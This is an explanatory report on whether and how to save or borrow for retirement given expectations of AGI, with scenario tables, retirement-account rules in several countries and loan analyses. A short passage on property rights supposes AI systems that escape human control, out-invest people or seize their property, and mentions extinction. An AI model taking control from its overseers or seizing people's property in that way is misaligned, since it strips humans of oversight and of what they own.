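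So far there are promises but no system a saver could rely on. InternetUA's *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Musk has promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States and that Anthropic has decided to put a large part of its shares into a public-benefit fund. Nobody knows whether Musk will keep his promise, and one share given to a child would not help a 50-year-old with no pension.

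### Land and status

Some things would stay scarce even if robots could make almost anything. Trammell and Patel give the example of the world's most beautiful beach, whose price very rich people might bid up. Money would still be useful for buying such things, but ordinary savings might not keep up with their prices. If everyone's income rises twentyfold and the number of beaches stays the same, beach prices might also rise about twentyfold. A saved dollar that has grown to $1.63 would then buy only about a twelfth as much beach as a dollar buys today. To keep up, a saver would have to own the beach itself or investments that grow as fast as incomes.

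Ordinary land is less certain to rise in value. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income and might not receive much more for a long time. They note that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's price comes from the building and its closeness to other people, and they expect both to matter less in an automated economy. Varghese is more skeptical that housing will become cheap, since people will still compete for homes near a particular school or workplace.

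Status is scarce because one person can rise in rank only if another falls. Thompson argues that people judge their lives mainly by comparison, which would explain why great abundance might leave them dissatisfied. For someone who cares a lot about rank, money would keep some of its value even in the shared-abundance outcome. Mowshowitz, by contrast, would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to aging, even if other people owned galaxies. Savers can reasonably disagree about this because they want money for different things.

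### Whether owners keep what they own

Savings are useful after AGI only if their owners can still claim them. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares today's owners to the landed aristocrats who controlled most capital before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance within one or two centuries, even in countries without a violent revolution. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and farmland gave its owners no share in them. Buying a piece of every existing company would not have kept them dominant, because much of the growth came from companies that did not yet exist. Modern index funds likewise miss most startups.

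Commenters on the post disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who survived and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Aristocrats who lost influence but kept a comfortable income did well enough by the standards of someone saving for old age, so the more worrying precedent for savers is the families whose property revolutionaries seized.

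Mowshowitz objects mainly that Trammell and Patel assume humans will stay in control and the law will protect human property indefinitely. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property rights against a superintelligence to waving a crayon-written ownership claim at the sea. Even if AIs obeyed the law, Mowshowitz expects that any with property rights would invest better than people and end up owning nearly everything. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought humans could keep most of their capital if AIs reliably worked for their owners, because the owners would then have equally capable advisers. Whether people keep their savings therefore depends partly on whether they can control AI, and failing to control it could also cause extinction.

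Taxation is a smaller threat to ordinary savers. Trammell and Patel want governments to tax large holdings of capital heavily and subsidize small inheritances, so someone with $200,000 would probably gain. A government that taxed ordinary savers more heavily than this might also pay everyone a generous income, and they would then need their savings less. An AI or a dictator that seized property without paying people anything would do much more harm.

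If a government replaced the dollar on bad terms, or let inflation destroy its value, people with cash and ordinary bonds would lose most of their savings. Shares and land are claims on real things and could keep their value if the law still recognized their owners.

### Small savings beside large fortunes

Some people hope that a modest investment made before AGI will grow into a permanent share of enormous wealth, perhaps including resources beyond Earth. Trammell and Patel's argument gives this hope some support. They expect that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk.

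An ordinary saver starts too far behind for this to be a good reason to save. Musk's $924 billion is about nine million times $100,000, and still about three million times the $300,000 a person might save by giving up every holiday. The hope also requires a strange society, unequal enough to shut billions of people out of the new wealth yet lawful enough for the most powerful owners to respect a small investor's account. Trammell and Patel advise people who want to catch up to take unusually large risks, and add that "you will probably go bust".

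How rich other people are matters much less to someone saving for food and rent. At a 5% return, $300,000 pays $15,000 a year and $100,000 pays $5,000. A person living on $20,000 a year in the job-loss outcome would very much notice the extra $10,000, even though neither sum would buy any influence over the future.

### How much the disagreements change the value of saving

The next table shows what a dollar saved today would be worth to the illustrative saver in each outcome, compared with spending it now. The last column is the average of those values, weighted by the saver's probabilities for the outcomes (15%, 30%, 30% and 25%, in column order).

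The first row repeats the earlier assumptions. In the second row, AGI makes capital so productive that the dollar grows to $10 instead of $1.63. In the third, public payments let people who lose their jobs spend $200,000 a year instead of $20,000. The last two rows keep the first row's assumptions but reduce the chance that savers can still claim their money after AGI.

| View of money after AGI | Ordinary | Extinction | Shared abundance | Job loss | Weighted total |
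|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumptions | 8.64 | 0 | 0.08 | 4.07 | 2.34 |
| Ownership pays much more | 8.64 | 0 | 0.50 | 25.00 | 7.70 |
| Everyone shares the gains | 8.64 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.42 |
| Half a chance of keeping savings | 8.64 | 0 | 0.04 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| No chance of keeping savings | 8.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 |

The high total in the second row applies to someone with almost no savings. If the saver already had $40,000 and it also grew tenfold, the resulting $400,000 would pay $20,000 a year at a 5% return. In the job-loss outcome, that would double their spending and halve the value of an extra dollar, from 25 to 12.5.

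The total is above 1 in every row, so this saver should save the next dollar whichever view is right. The ordinary outcome alone adds 1.30 to each total, which is enough to justify saving. Musk could therefore be right about life after AGI and his advice could still be bad for this saver. If everyone shared the gains, the chance of the ordinary outcome would have to fall below about 10% before spending the next dollar became the better choice.

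## How much to save for retirement, and in which accounts

The illustrative saver gains by saving the next dollar, but that does not settle how much to save in total. David Denkenberger proposed a rule for this in *How much money should we be saving for retirement* (March 2025). A person estimates the probability that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, then saves that percentage of what they would save if they did not expect transformative AI. The illustrative saver puts the probability at 15%, so they would save $1,500 a year instead of, say, $10,000. A saver who trusted the expert panel, whose figures imply about 50%, would save $5,000.

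Denkenberger published the rule as a rough draft. He had started on a more complicated model but thought people were more likely to use something simple. His first calculations suggested that people who don't want to increase their risk of running out of money should save somewhat more than the rule allows. He also made exceptions for people whose jobs AI will soon automate or whose employers contribute generously to their pensions.

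### Testing the rule

A small model shows how far off the rule might be. Suppose a person's life has two equally long periods, work and retirement. They earn $100,000 a year in the first and nothing in the second, their savings only keep up with inflation, and q is the probability that savings will matter in retirement. At the best plan, the last dollar is worth as much saved as spent, so 1/(present spending)^gamma equals q/(later spending)^gamma. Rearranging gives

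later spending ÷ present spending = q^(1/gamma)

If savings are certain to matter, q is 1 and the person saves half their income. The illustrative saver's q is 0.4, the combined probability of the ordinary and job-loss outcomes.

| Plan | Saved each year | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Savings certain to matter | $50,000 | none |
| Model, gamma of 1 | $28,600 | 43% |
| Model, gamma of 2 | $38,700 | 23% |
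| Model, gamma of 3 | $42,400 | 15% |
| Denkenberger's rule | $7,500 | 85% |

The gap arises partly because the rule gives savings no value once AGI arrives. It scales saving by the 15% chance of the ordinary outcome and leaves out the 25% chance of job loss. But scaling by the full 40% would still cut saving by 60%, more than the model recommends at any gamma in the table.

The rest of the gap comes from the marginal value of money. A person who made the 60% cut would spend $80,000 a year while working and $20,000 in retirement. With a gamma of 1, an extra dollar would then be worth four times as much in retirement as now, or 1.6 times as much after multiplying by the 40% chance of needing it, so the cut is too large. Each dollar they move back into savings makes the next dollar saved less valuable, until, at savings of $28,600, an extra dollar is worth the same saved or spent.

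The rule's 85% cut is right in this model only if the saver's gamma is about 0.36. Such a person would choose a coin flip between living on $30,000 and $90,000 a year over any guaranteed income below about $57,000, while someone with a gamma of 2 would accept a guaranteed $45,000 instead of the coin flip. The rule works better for people who think the job-loss outcome is impossible. With q at 0.15, the model recommends a 74% cut at a gamma of 1 and a 31% cut at a gamma of 3.

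### State pensions and investment returns

A state pension justifies a deeper cut in retirement saving, because a person who saves too little still has something to live on. The average retired American gets $2,095 a month, or about $25,000 a year, from Social Security, the US state pension, according to *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026). With that pension, the person in the model would save $37,500 a year if savings were certain to matter. With q at 0.4, they would save $10,700 if gamma is 1, a cut of 71%, and $28,000 if gamma is 3, a cut of 25%.

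These figures assume that Social Security will still pay pensions after AGI. The program is funded mainly by a tax on wages, and that revenue would collapse if AGI replaced most paid work. Congress could fund pensions another way, but a saver who fears mass job loss should not count on a full pension.

Higher investment returns make no difference to how much someone with a gamma of 1 and no pension should save, because each dollar saved buys more, but a richer retiree values each purchase proportionally less. A more cautious person saves less when returns are high, because a smaller sum is enough. With a gamma of 3, growth of 5% a year for thirty years reduces the best amount to save from $42,400 to $21,700.

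High returns are a stronger reason to save more for people who have a pension. At a gamma of 1, the same growth raises the best amount to save for someone with the $25,000 pension from $10,700 to $24,400. The pension stays the same size while savings grow, so savings can do more to raise the person's standard of living.

### The case for saving more than before

Some people with short timelines think they should save more than they otherwise would. Benjamin Todd's *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) recommends building up substantial savings in case wages collapse, and "Save more money" is also a topic in his interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI*. Annapurna's *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026) asked LessWrong readers that question in November, and neither of the two people who replied had stopped.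 One wrote that people who expect a "permanent underclass" should try to stay out of it, which is no reason to save less. The other was being more careful with money, and pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still has a 20% chance of a whole life to plan for.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why wages might collapse. It uses a standard formula for output, A × L^a × K^b, where A is technology, L is labor and K is capital. A worker's wage is what one more worker adds to output, and each extra worker adds less if technology and capital stay the same. AGI would add a huge number of artificial workers. If a is 0.6 and the labor supply grows a hundredfold, wages fall by 84%. But technology and capital would also grow, perhaps fast enough to prevent the fall, so Epoch AI calls the argument plausible but not airtight.

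The two-period model cannot represent this danger, because it assumes wages last until retirement. Suppose instead that the illustrative saver, aged 35, earns $80,000 a year and will live to 85 if there is no extinction. In a world without AI, 30 years of wages have to pay for 50 years of life, so the saver would save 40% of their income and spend $48,000 a year (ignoring interest, tax and a state pension). Now suppose AGI arrives when the saver is 45, if it arrives at all, and the four outcomes have the same probabilities as before. In the job-loss outcome, wages stop at 45, with 40 years still to pay for. The table shows the best share of income to save over the next ten years.

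| What the saver has in the job-loss outcome | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings only | 53% | 67% |
| Savings and $8,000 a year in public support | 36% | 55% |
| Savings and $20,000 a year in public support | 14% | 37% |
| The same $20,000, and savings grow tenfold when AGI arrives | 49% | 35% |

Denkenberger's rule would give 6%, which is too low in every row of the table. His exception for people who will soon lose their jobs covers this case, and the table shows how large that exception can be. With no public support, the saver should save more than in a world without AI, despite a 60% chance that the money will be useless.

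The case for saving more depends heavily on how little the saver would otherwise have. With a gamma of 1, the saver should save more than the normal 40% only if public support would be less than about $6,000 a year or savings would grow enormously. People who agree about AGI may therefore still disagree about saving because they expect different levels of public support. One commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argued that people outside the United States have more reason to invest because their governments have no major AI companies to tax.

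Even heavy saving might not be enough. *How to Die Optimally* (2026) models a worker whose income shrinks exponentially because of AI, so that lifetime earnings can't pay for subsistence indefinitely. If an $80,000 salary shrinks by 20% each year and savings earn 5%, all the worker's future wages are worth about $336,000 today, while spending $20,000 a year for 50 years would cost about $383,000. No saving plan can close that gap, but savings that fall short still help. The saver in the first row of the table, with a gamma of 1, would have about $424,000 at 45, which provides a poor living of $10,600 a year for forty years.

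*Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, however, concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050. Its first piece of advice is "Take the Italy trip", because the trip will add relatively little to life if everyone becomes rich and will be impossible if everyone is dead.

Under this report's earlier assumptions, the post's conclusion holds only if the chance of needing the money is below about 12%. In the ordinary outcome, a dollar kept for thirty years is worth 8.64 times as much as a dollar spent now, so saving it breaks even when the chance of needing it is about 1 in 8.64. The post gives AGI a more than 80% chance of arriving by 2037, so its conclusion could be right for someone who shares that forecast and has little fear of job loss, but it doesn't follow for the illustrative saver. The post also makes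 an exception for saving that adds near-term flexibility, and limits its claim to people saving for a retirement that resembles 2026.

One reader of the post had a reason to save that the gamma formula leaves out. For that person, money becomes much more valuable around the point where they could stop working and live on their investments. They would rather reach that point a few days earlier than buy most things that might improve their life now. A reply in *Rational retirement plans* also recommends a large reserve, so that people with short timelines can leave their jobs and spend a few years on AI safety. Such savings are useful before AGI arrives, so they keep their value even for someone who expects extinction afterwards, as long as that person can access the money in time.

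### Kaufman's case for retirement accounts

In 2027 an American worker under 50 can put up to $25,500 into a 401(k) and $7,500 into an IRA, according to Stimson (2026), in *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027*. An IRA is an individual retirement account, which people open themselves rather than through an employer. The limits total $33,000, slightly more than the $32,000 the illustrative saver would put away at a 40% saving rate. They could therefore keep anywhere from none to nearly all of their savings in retirement accounts.

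Whether to use a retirement account depends on whether the saver might need the money before retirement and how much it would cost to withdraw it early. People with short timelines often avoid these accounts because they don't want to lock money up until old age. Fear of extinction isn't a good reason to avoid them, because it affects how much to save but not where to save it.

Jeff Kaufman (2024), in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, argues that using a retirement account would cost someone who expects AGI soon less than people think. He compares a Roth 401(k) with an ordinary investment account. Workers pay income tax on their wages before putting them into either. Growth in the Roth account is then tax-free if the owner waits until age 59½ to withdraw it, while the owner of an ordinary account pays capital gains tax, even on growth that only keeps up with inflation. If prices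 and a $10,000 investment both double, the owner of the ordinary account can buy no more than before but owes $1,500 at a 15% rate.

His main practical point is that owners can withdraw their own Roth contributions early. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) charges an additional 10% tax on most withdrawals before age 59½. IRS's *Topic no. 557, Additional tax on early distributions* explains that this is added to ordinary income tax and applies only to the part of a withdrawal that counts as income. It therefore does not apply to contributions on which the worker has already paid tax, as the IRS (2018) confirmed in a tip for taxpayers.

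A Roth 401(k) is more complicated because each early withdrawal includes a proportional share of the gains. Kaufman suggests moving the money into a Roth IRA, where contributions come out first, but notes that some employers don't allow this until the worker leaves. That might be a problem for someone who wants to buy a house while keeping the same job, though it may not matter much to someone who fears being laid off.

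Kaufman overstates the case when he writes that after five years there are also ways to take out the gains "tax-free". His example is substantially equal periodic payments, a series of withdrawals spread over the owner's life expectancy. These payments avoid only the additional 10% tax, and the owner still owes income tax on any gains withdrawn before 59½. Once a Roth IRA has been open for five years, gains can be withdrawn free of both taxes in a few cases, such as disability or buying a first home, with a $10,000 limit for the home.

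The two kinds of account also have different exceptions. This table shows the ones on the IRS list that are most relevant to someone who might lose a job or want to change plans.

| Reason for withdrawing before 59½ | 10% charge waived for a 401(k)? | 10% charge waived for an IRA? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the employer at 55 or older | Yes | No |
| Equal payments over life expectancy | Yes | Yes |
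| Health insurance premiums while unemployed | No | Yes |
| College costs | No | Yes |
| First home, up to $10,000 | No | Yes |
| Emergency expenses, up to $1,000 a year | Yes | Yes |

Losing a job before 55 does not by itself exempt someone from the 10% charge on early withdrawals. A 45-year-old with $300,000 in a traditional account, where the owner pays income tax on withdrawals instead of contributions, could avoid the charge by withdrawing equal payments of roughly $17,000 a year. But they would have to keep to that schedule until 59½ or owe the charge on what they had already withdrawn. If a 56-year-old loses a job and moves their 401(k) into an IRA, that money no longer qualifies for the exception for people who lose a job at 55 or later.

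### Creditors and means tests

Kaufman also thinks retirement accounts are safer than ordinary ones if the saver gets into financial trouble. He says bankruptcy law protects about the first $1.5 million, and that people who lose lawsuits can keep their 401(k)s but not their IRAs. The bankruptcy limit is now about $1.7 million and applies only to IRAs, so 401(k)s are better protected than he suggests. Outside bankruptcy, state law determines how much of an IRA creditors can take, so moving money from a 401(k) to a Roth IRA for easier access may expose it to lawsuits.

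The IRS list of exceptions to this protection includes money that the IRS seizes for unpaid taxes and money that a divorce court awards to a former spouse. Neither exception is related to AI, but a person who loses their income is more likely to fall behind on taxes.

Kaufman's point about means tests could matter more if people lose their jobs to AGI. Many programs that help people with little money ignore retirement savings but count ordinary investments. He gives college financial aid as a partial exception, because some colleges look at retirement accounts, although he says they often disregard them. Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor Americans who are old or disabled, is another exception because it counts retirement money that the applicant could withdraw.

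He expects future rules to treat retirement accounts leniently too. If a government responded to mass unemployment by paying only people with few assets, someone with $100,000 in an ordinary account might have to spend most of it before receiving anything, while someone with the same amount in a 401(k) might qualify immediately. This is a reasonable guess about the United States, but governments have also taken over retirement savings, as Argentina did with its citizens' private pension accounts in 2008.

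### Countries that lock pensions

Kaufman limits his argument to the United States, and it would fail in much of the world. In the United Kingdom, people normally cannot draw on a private pension before 55, and the minimum age rises to 57 in April 2028. The main exception is serious illness. Other early withdrawals can incur tax charges of 55%. Someone who is 35 now and loses their job to AI at 45 would normally have to wait at least 12 years to use a British pension.

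For British savers, the Individual Savings Account (ISA) is a good alternative to a pension. They can put in up to £20,000 a year from taxed income, pay no tax on the growth and withdraw the money whenever they like. It resembles a Roth IRA without the early-withdrawal charge on gains. A British saver who expects AGI soon has much more reason than an American to avoid a pension for savings beyond what an employer will match.

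Australia gives workers less choice. Employers must pay 12% of most workers' wages into a retirement fund, and workers generally can't withdraw the money until they are at least 60. People who have received government income support for 26 weeks can apply to withdraw up to A$10,000 a year for severe hardship. Australians who want money for the decade around AGI's arrival have to save it outside the fund.

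Governments can loosen these rules in a crisis. During the 2020 Covid pandemic, Australia let people who had lost work withdraw up to A$20,000 from their retirement funds, and the United States temporarily waived its 10% charge for many savers. A wave of job losses from AI might prompt similar measures. Relying on them would be unwise, since A$20,000 replaces only a few months of typical spending and legislators might act late.

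### When an employer match outweighs the charge

Many employers add money, called a match, to a worker's retirement account when the worker contributes. *Is My Money Going to Run Out in Retirement?*, a US government guide, advises workers to take full advantage of the match. In its example, the employer adds 50 cents for every dollar the worker saves, up to 5% of pay.

Under those terms, the example saver earning $80,000 would contribute $4,000 a year and receive another $2,000. Suppose they need the money in five years, their income tax rate is 22% both now and then, capital gains tax is 15%, and investments grow by 5% a year. An early withdrawal from a traditional 401(k) would be taxed at 32%, which is the 22% income tax plus the additional 10%. If the saver used an ordinary account or a Roth IRA instead, they would first pay $880 in tax on the $4,000 and invest the remaining $3,120.

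| Where the $4,000 of pay goes | Money to spend after five years |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account | $3,853 |
| Traditional 401(k) without a match | $3,471 |
| Traditional 401(k) with a 50% match | $5,207 |
| Roth IRA, withdrawing everything | $3,706 |

With the match, the 401(k) leaves the saver 35% better off than the ordinary account, even after the charge. Without it, they are 10% worse off. Leaving out tax on gains in the ordinary account, contributing wins if

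(1 + match) × (1 − later tax rate − 0.10) > 1 − present tax rate

At a tax rate of 22%, the employer match needs to be at least 15 cents per dollar for a worker who withdraws the money early to break even. Taking account of capital gains tax reduces that to 11 cents. Most matches are far more generous, so a worker who is offered one should usually contribute enough to get all of it, even if they expect to withdraw early.

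The 401(k) compares better if the saver loses their job. If they have almost no other income in the year they withdraw, they may owe no income tax and pay only the 10% early-withdrawal penalty. The unmatched $4,000 would then be worth $4,595, against $3,982 in the ordinary account. Contributing comes out ahead even without a match because the saver avoided 22% tax on the money while employed and pays only 10% to withdraw it.

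A Roth IRA is a cheap compromise for savings that get no employer match. A saver who withdraws everything after five years ends up $147 worse off than with an ordinary account. One who withdraws only the $3,120 they contributed owes nothing, and the gains keep growing. One who leaves the money in for thirty years ends up about $1,555 better off.

The main risk to the matched contribution is *vesting*, the time a worker must stay with an employer before the match belongs to them. American employers can make workers wait three years for the whole match, or release it in stages over six years. Under the six-year schedule, someone who left after five years would keep 80% of the match and have about $4,860 in the example, well above the balance in the ordinary account. Someone who left after one year might keep none of the match, and would then have done better with the ordinary account.

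A British worker who needed the money in five years would reach the opposite conclusion. With the same contributions and growth, a pension would be worth about £7,660 but only £3,450 after a 55% charge, while an ISA would leave about £4,080 for someone who pays income tax at 20%. The match is still worth taking if the worker has enough accessible savings for the next few years, because it raises the value of every pound they contribute by half.

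### Mistakes that are expensive to undo

Skipping an employer match is the easiest of these mistakes to make. Daniel Ellsberg and a colleague declined to join RAND's pension plan, which was "extremely generous", according to the memoir Nielsen quotes. Even if they were right to save little, a generous employer contribution might have justified joining. For the illustrative saver, a year's matched contribution of $6,000 grows to nearly $26,000 by age 65. A worker who misses a year can't claim that year's match later.

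Saving only in retirement accounts can be almost as costly. Standard advice is to keep about six months' spending in accessible savings, or $24,000 for someone who spends $48,000 a year. That advice comes from an economy where most people who lose a job find another fairly soon. If AI displaces many people in the same profession at once, six months may not be enough. The $1,000 emergency exception would cover about a week of this saver's spending, so someone without accessible savings could pay the 10% charge on everything else they withdraw, perhaps after a fall in the market. Roth contributions can serve as a second reserve, but only if the owner has already moved them to an account that allows withdrawals.

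Savers also make a mistake if they treat the decision as permanent. Denkenberger expected most of his readers, who were fairly young, to revise their saving as they learned more. A person who cuts back today can set a date to reconsider, or agree with a partner on what evidence would change their mind. If the illustrative saver reaches 45 without AGI, the chance that savings will matter rises from 40% to 56%. At a gamma of 1, the two-period model's recommended saving rate then rises from 28.6% of income to 35.9%, not counting any extra saving to make up for saving less earlier.

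In the United States, savers can withdraw their Roth IRA contributions later, but they can't use past years' limits to make up for contributions they skipped. Someone who is undecided about AGI can therefore contribute now and withdraw the money if they change their mind. Savers elsewhere may not have that option. They have to decide in advance how much money they can do without until their late fifties in Britain, or until at least 60 in Australia.

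## Whether to borrow against the future

Someone who expects to be dead or rich before old age could borrow money as well as save less. They could spend the loan or give it away now, and put off repayment until a time when they expect it won't matter.

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that anyone who is sure AGI is near should think loans are too cheap. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices already reflect all public information. If investors expected AGI soon, people would save less and interest rates would be far higher. The paper's example is a person who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, a $10 loan costs this person only $5 on average, because half the time nobody is left to repay it. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest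 rate reaches 100%. The paper mentions spending the money on "wild parties", but mainly suggests giving it to AI safety work.

Borrowing to spend works even if nobody else comes to share the borrower's forecast, as Chow and colleagues point out. In comments on the post, which Mowshowitz's *On AI and Interest Rates* (2023) recommends, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that someone who somehow knew the world would end in 2030 should not bother saving for retirement, but could not necessarily make money by betting on higher interest rates. That bet pays only if most investors accept that the end is coming, and do so early enough for the winner to enjoy the money.

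*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (2023), a forum reply by Jakob, argues that believers who spend more can't move interest rates by themselves, because tens of millions of people would have to change their saving first. If that is right, loans could stay too cheap, from a believer's point of view, until AGI arrives.

### The price of a five-year loan

Suppose a person borrows $20,000 at 12% a year and repays everything in one sum after five years. They will owe 20,000 × 1.12^5, or $35,247. Suppose also that they are risk-neutral, which means they care only about average amounts, and that they discount the future at 3%, so $1.03 next year is worth the same to them as $1 today. The repayment is then equivalent to $30,404 today. If p is the chance that repayment never matters, because the borrower is dead or very rich by then, the loan pays when

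(1 − p) × 30,404 < 20,000

so p has to exceed about 34%. For other loans repaid in one sum, the threshold is

1 − ((1 + discount rate) ÷ (1 + interest rate))^years

| Interest rate | Threshold if repaid after 5 years | Threshold if repaid after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7.21% (a mortgage) | 18% | 33% |
| 12% | 34% | 57% |
| 22% (a credit card) | 57% | 82% |

Even very pessimistic forecasts may not justify borrowing. Soares thinks there is more than a 50% chance that humanity doesn't have a decade left. If the chance were exactly 50%, with the same risk every year, the chance of extinction within five years would be 29%. That would justify a loan at 7.21% but not one at 12%. The illustrative saver is less likely to escape repayment. If their 60% chance of AGI in the next ten years is spread evenly over that period, they have a 21% chance of being dead or rich after five years and a 42% chance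 after ten.

Most people are also risk-averse. Suppose someone with a gamma of 1 normally spends $50,000 a year. They spend the whole loan in one year, and in the year it falls due they have $14,753 to live on after repaying it. The threshold for the five-year loan at 12% then rises from 34% to 68%. They could soften the repayment year by saving beforehand, but then they would be cutting their spending before AGI had a chance to cancel the debt. Mowshowitz argues that someone who means to repay a loan due in 2033 has to start preparing now, and so hasn't gained much.

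### Why installments spoil the plan

Ordinary lenders require monthly payments. A five-year personal loan of $20,000 at 12% costs $445 a month, starting almost immediately. The table shows how little of the debt might remain if AGI led to its cancellation.

| AGI arrives after | Installments already paid | Debt still owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $5,300 | $16,900 |
| 2 years | $10,700 | $13,400 |
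| 3 years | $16,000 | $9,500 |
| 4 years | $21,400 | $5,000 |
| 5 years | $26,700 | nothing |

Suppose a risk-neutral borrower thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will make repayment irrelevant within five years, with every month equally likely. The loan repaid in one sum is worth about $7,800 to them, and the installment loan about $2,600. If they are slightly wrong about the date, they could lose money on the installment loan.

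A borrower could use part of the loan to pay the early installments, but would then have less left for other uses. They could also take out a new loan to repay the old one, as long as they still had a job and a good credit record. Depending on new loans every few years is risky for someone who expects AI to disrupt the economy.

### Four kinds of loan

Loans differ in how much debt is left when AGI arrives and in what happens if the borrower can't pay. The average rate on an American 30-year fixed-rate mortgage was 7.21% in early December 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Mortgage rates remain near 2026 high as 30-year rate stays at 7.21%* (2026). The other entries in the table describe typical American terms, which vary by lender and state.

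| Loan | Interest rate | Repayment | Collateral | If the borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate mortgage | 7.21% | Equal monthly payments, usually for 30 years | The home | Foreclosure, and in some states a claim for any shortfall |
| Home-equity loan | Usually higher than a first mortgage | Equal monthly payments, often for 10 to 15 years | The home, after the first mortgage | Possible foreclosure, even if first-mortgage payments are up to date |
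| Federal student loan | For undergraduates, 2.05 points above a ten-year Treasury yield each May, then fixed | Starts six months after leaving college and can depend on income | None | The government can take part of wages and tax refunds without suing, and bankruptcy rarely cancels the debt |
| Credit card | Usually above 20% | A small minimum each month | None | Collectors, lawsuits and a damaged credit record, though bankruptcy usually cancels the debt |

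A mortgage comes closest to a cheap loan with a distant due date. On a $300,000 mortgage at 7.21%, the borrower pays $2,038 a month, mostly interest at first, and still owes about $259,000 after ten years. But the money has to buy a house, so it leaves extra cash for other purposes only if the buyer makes a smaller down payment or borrows more than they otherwise would.

A home-equity loan provides cash to spend, but it puts the home at risk to pay for something the borrower can't sell later. Credit cards are far too expensive for this plan, since even a risk-neutral borrower would need a 57% chance of escaping repayment within five years to justify using them.

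US federal student loans offer the best protection if AI takes the borrower's job. Under the income-based plan for new loans, a borrower whose income falls to $20,000 owes about $17 a month, and the government cancels whatever is left after 30 years. English student loans work similarly. Graduates repay 9% of earnings above about £25,000, and the debt ends after 40 years. Someone who expects AGI soon could reasonably borrow this way for a course they want to take. But they can't use the loan for a trip around the world, and the course may not be worth several years of the time they think they have left.

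### Mortgages and early repayment

Mowshowitz was asked whether people should take on "a ton of debt" that they never intend to repay, and he answered, "No, except for a mortgage." In 2021 he had taken out a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage at 2.5%. He wrote in *On AI and Interest Rates* that by January 2023 he had made more from the mortgage than from all his other income since taking it out. He had wanted the loan mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, but his forecast made him keener to borrow and willing to borrow more.

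A borrower with a long-term fixed-rate loan gains when interest rates rise. Someone who borrowed $300,000 at 2.5% five years ago would now owe about $264,000. Discounted at 7.21%, the remaining payments are worth only about $165,000, so inflation and higher rates have made the debt a much smaller burden than the balance suggests. American borrowers are also protected if rates fall, because they can usually refinance at a lower rate. British lenders typically fix the rate for only two to five years, so a British borrower would have much less protection against the high rates that Chow and colleagues expect.

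The opportunity has mostly gone for new borrowers. The average 30-year mortgage rate has risen by about a percentage point in the past year, from 6.19%, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). The US government now pays about 5.09% to borrow for ten years, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Mostly Hold Steady* (2026). A person who accepted the argument in 2023 and waited until now would pay more for the same loan. Inflation and government borrowing can also raise rates, so the increase does not show that markets have started to expect AGI.

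People who already have mortgages must decide whether to repay them early. For someone with a 2.5% loan, early repayment makes little sense when government bonds yield twice as much. Repaying a 7.21% loan earns a guaranteed 7.21%, which is hard to beat safely, but the money is then hard to get back out. Suppose a homeowner with a $300,000 mortgage at that rate loses their job. A spare $30,000 in the bank would cover almost 15 months of payments. If they had used it to reduce the debt instead, they would still owe $2,038 the next month, and a bank would be unlikely to offer a home-equity loan to someone with no salary. A person who fears job loss is therefore better off building an accessible reserve first.

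According to a commenter on Jakob's post, some investors who expect AGI soon also like cheap 30-year mortgages, because they think property rights will survive and want to hold more AI shares. They are borrowing to invest, which carries different risks from borrowing to spend.

### What lenders offer and what money can buy

Hardly any lender will give an ordinary person an unsecured loan with nothing due for 15 years, because most people who wanted one would default. Banks also lend mainly on the basis of income. Someone who quits work to enjoy what may be the world's last decade will find it hard to borrow, even if they own a lot, so they would have to borrow before quitting. A few people have instead made bets that work like loans, in which another person pays them now and collects later if the world survives.

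These limits reduce how much people can borrow and make borrowing more expensive. But someone who expects AGI soon would still have a reason to borrow $10,000 on good terms, even if they would prefer $200,000.

A more serious problem is that the borrower may have nothing worth buying. Mowshowitz claims that moving spending forward brings rapidly decreasing returns, and this matters more when the money is borrowed, because the borrower also pays interest. A person who already has a comfortable home and takes the holidays they want may get little from spending another $20,000. Someone who expects abundance has even less reason to hurry, since they think they will soon be able to buy almost anything.

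People with savings usually do better to spend them before borrowing. Someone who spends $20,000 from an account earning 5% gives up that interest, but this is less than they would pay on a loan at 12%. A loan makes more sense if the savings are locked in a pension or if the person wants to keep cash for emergencies. *On AI and Interest Rates* gives some weight to keeping cash, because accessible money could become extremely valuable during rapid change.

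Some people can bring their spending forward without borrowing. One reader of Mowshowitz's advice eats out more and lives in a slightly nicer apartment, and accepts that they may have to spend less or work longer if the world is still normal in 2050. They pay no interest and risk no foreclosure, but they are relying on there still being paid work for them.

Mowshowitz makes an exception for people who can improve the outcome by spending money now. Yudkowsky is similarly cautious, although his forecast is among the bleakest. In the same discussion, he ruled out borrowing until timelines were blatantly shorter and long-term loans were available, and then only if there was something useful to do with the money.

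### Debts that outlast the paycheck

The argument for borrowing now depends on AGI making repayment irrelevant. If AGI puts borrowers out of work, repayment becomes harder because they still owe the debt but no longer have wages to pay it.

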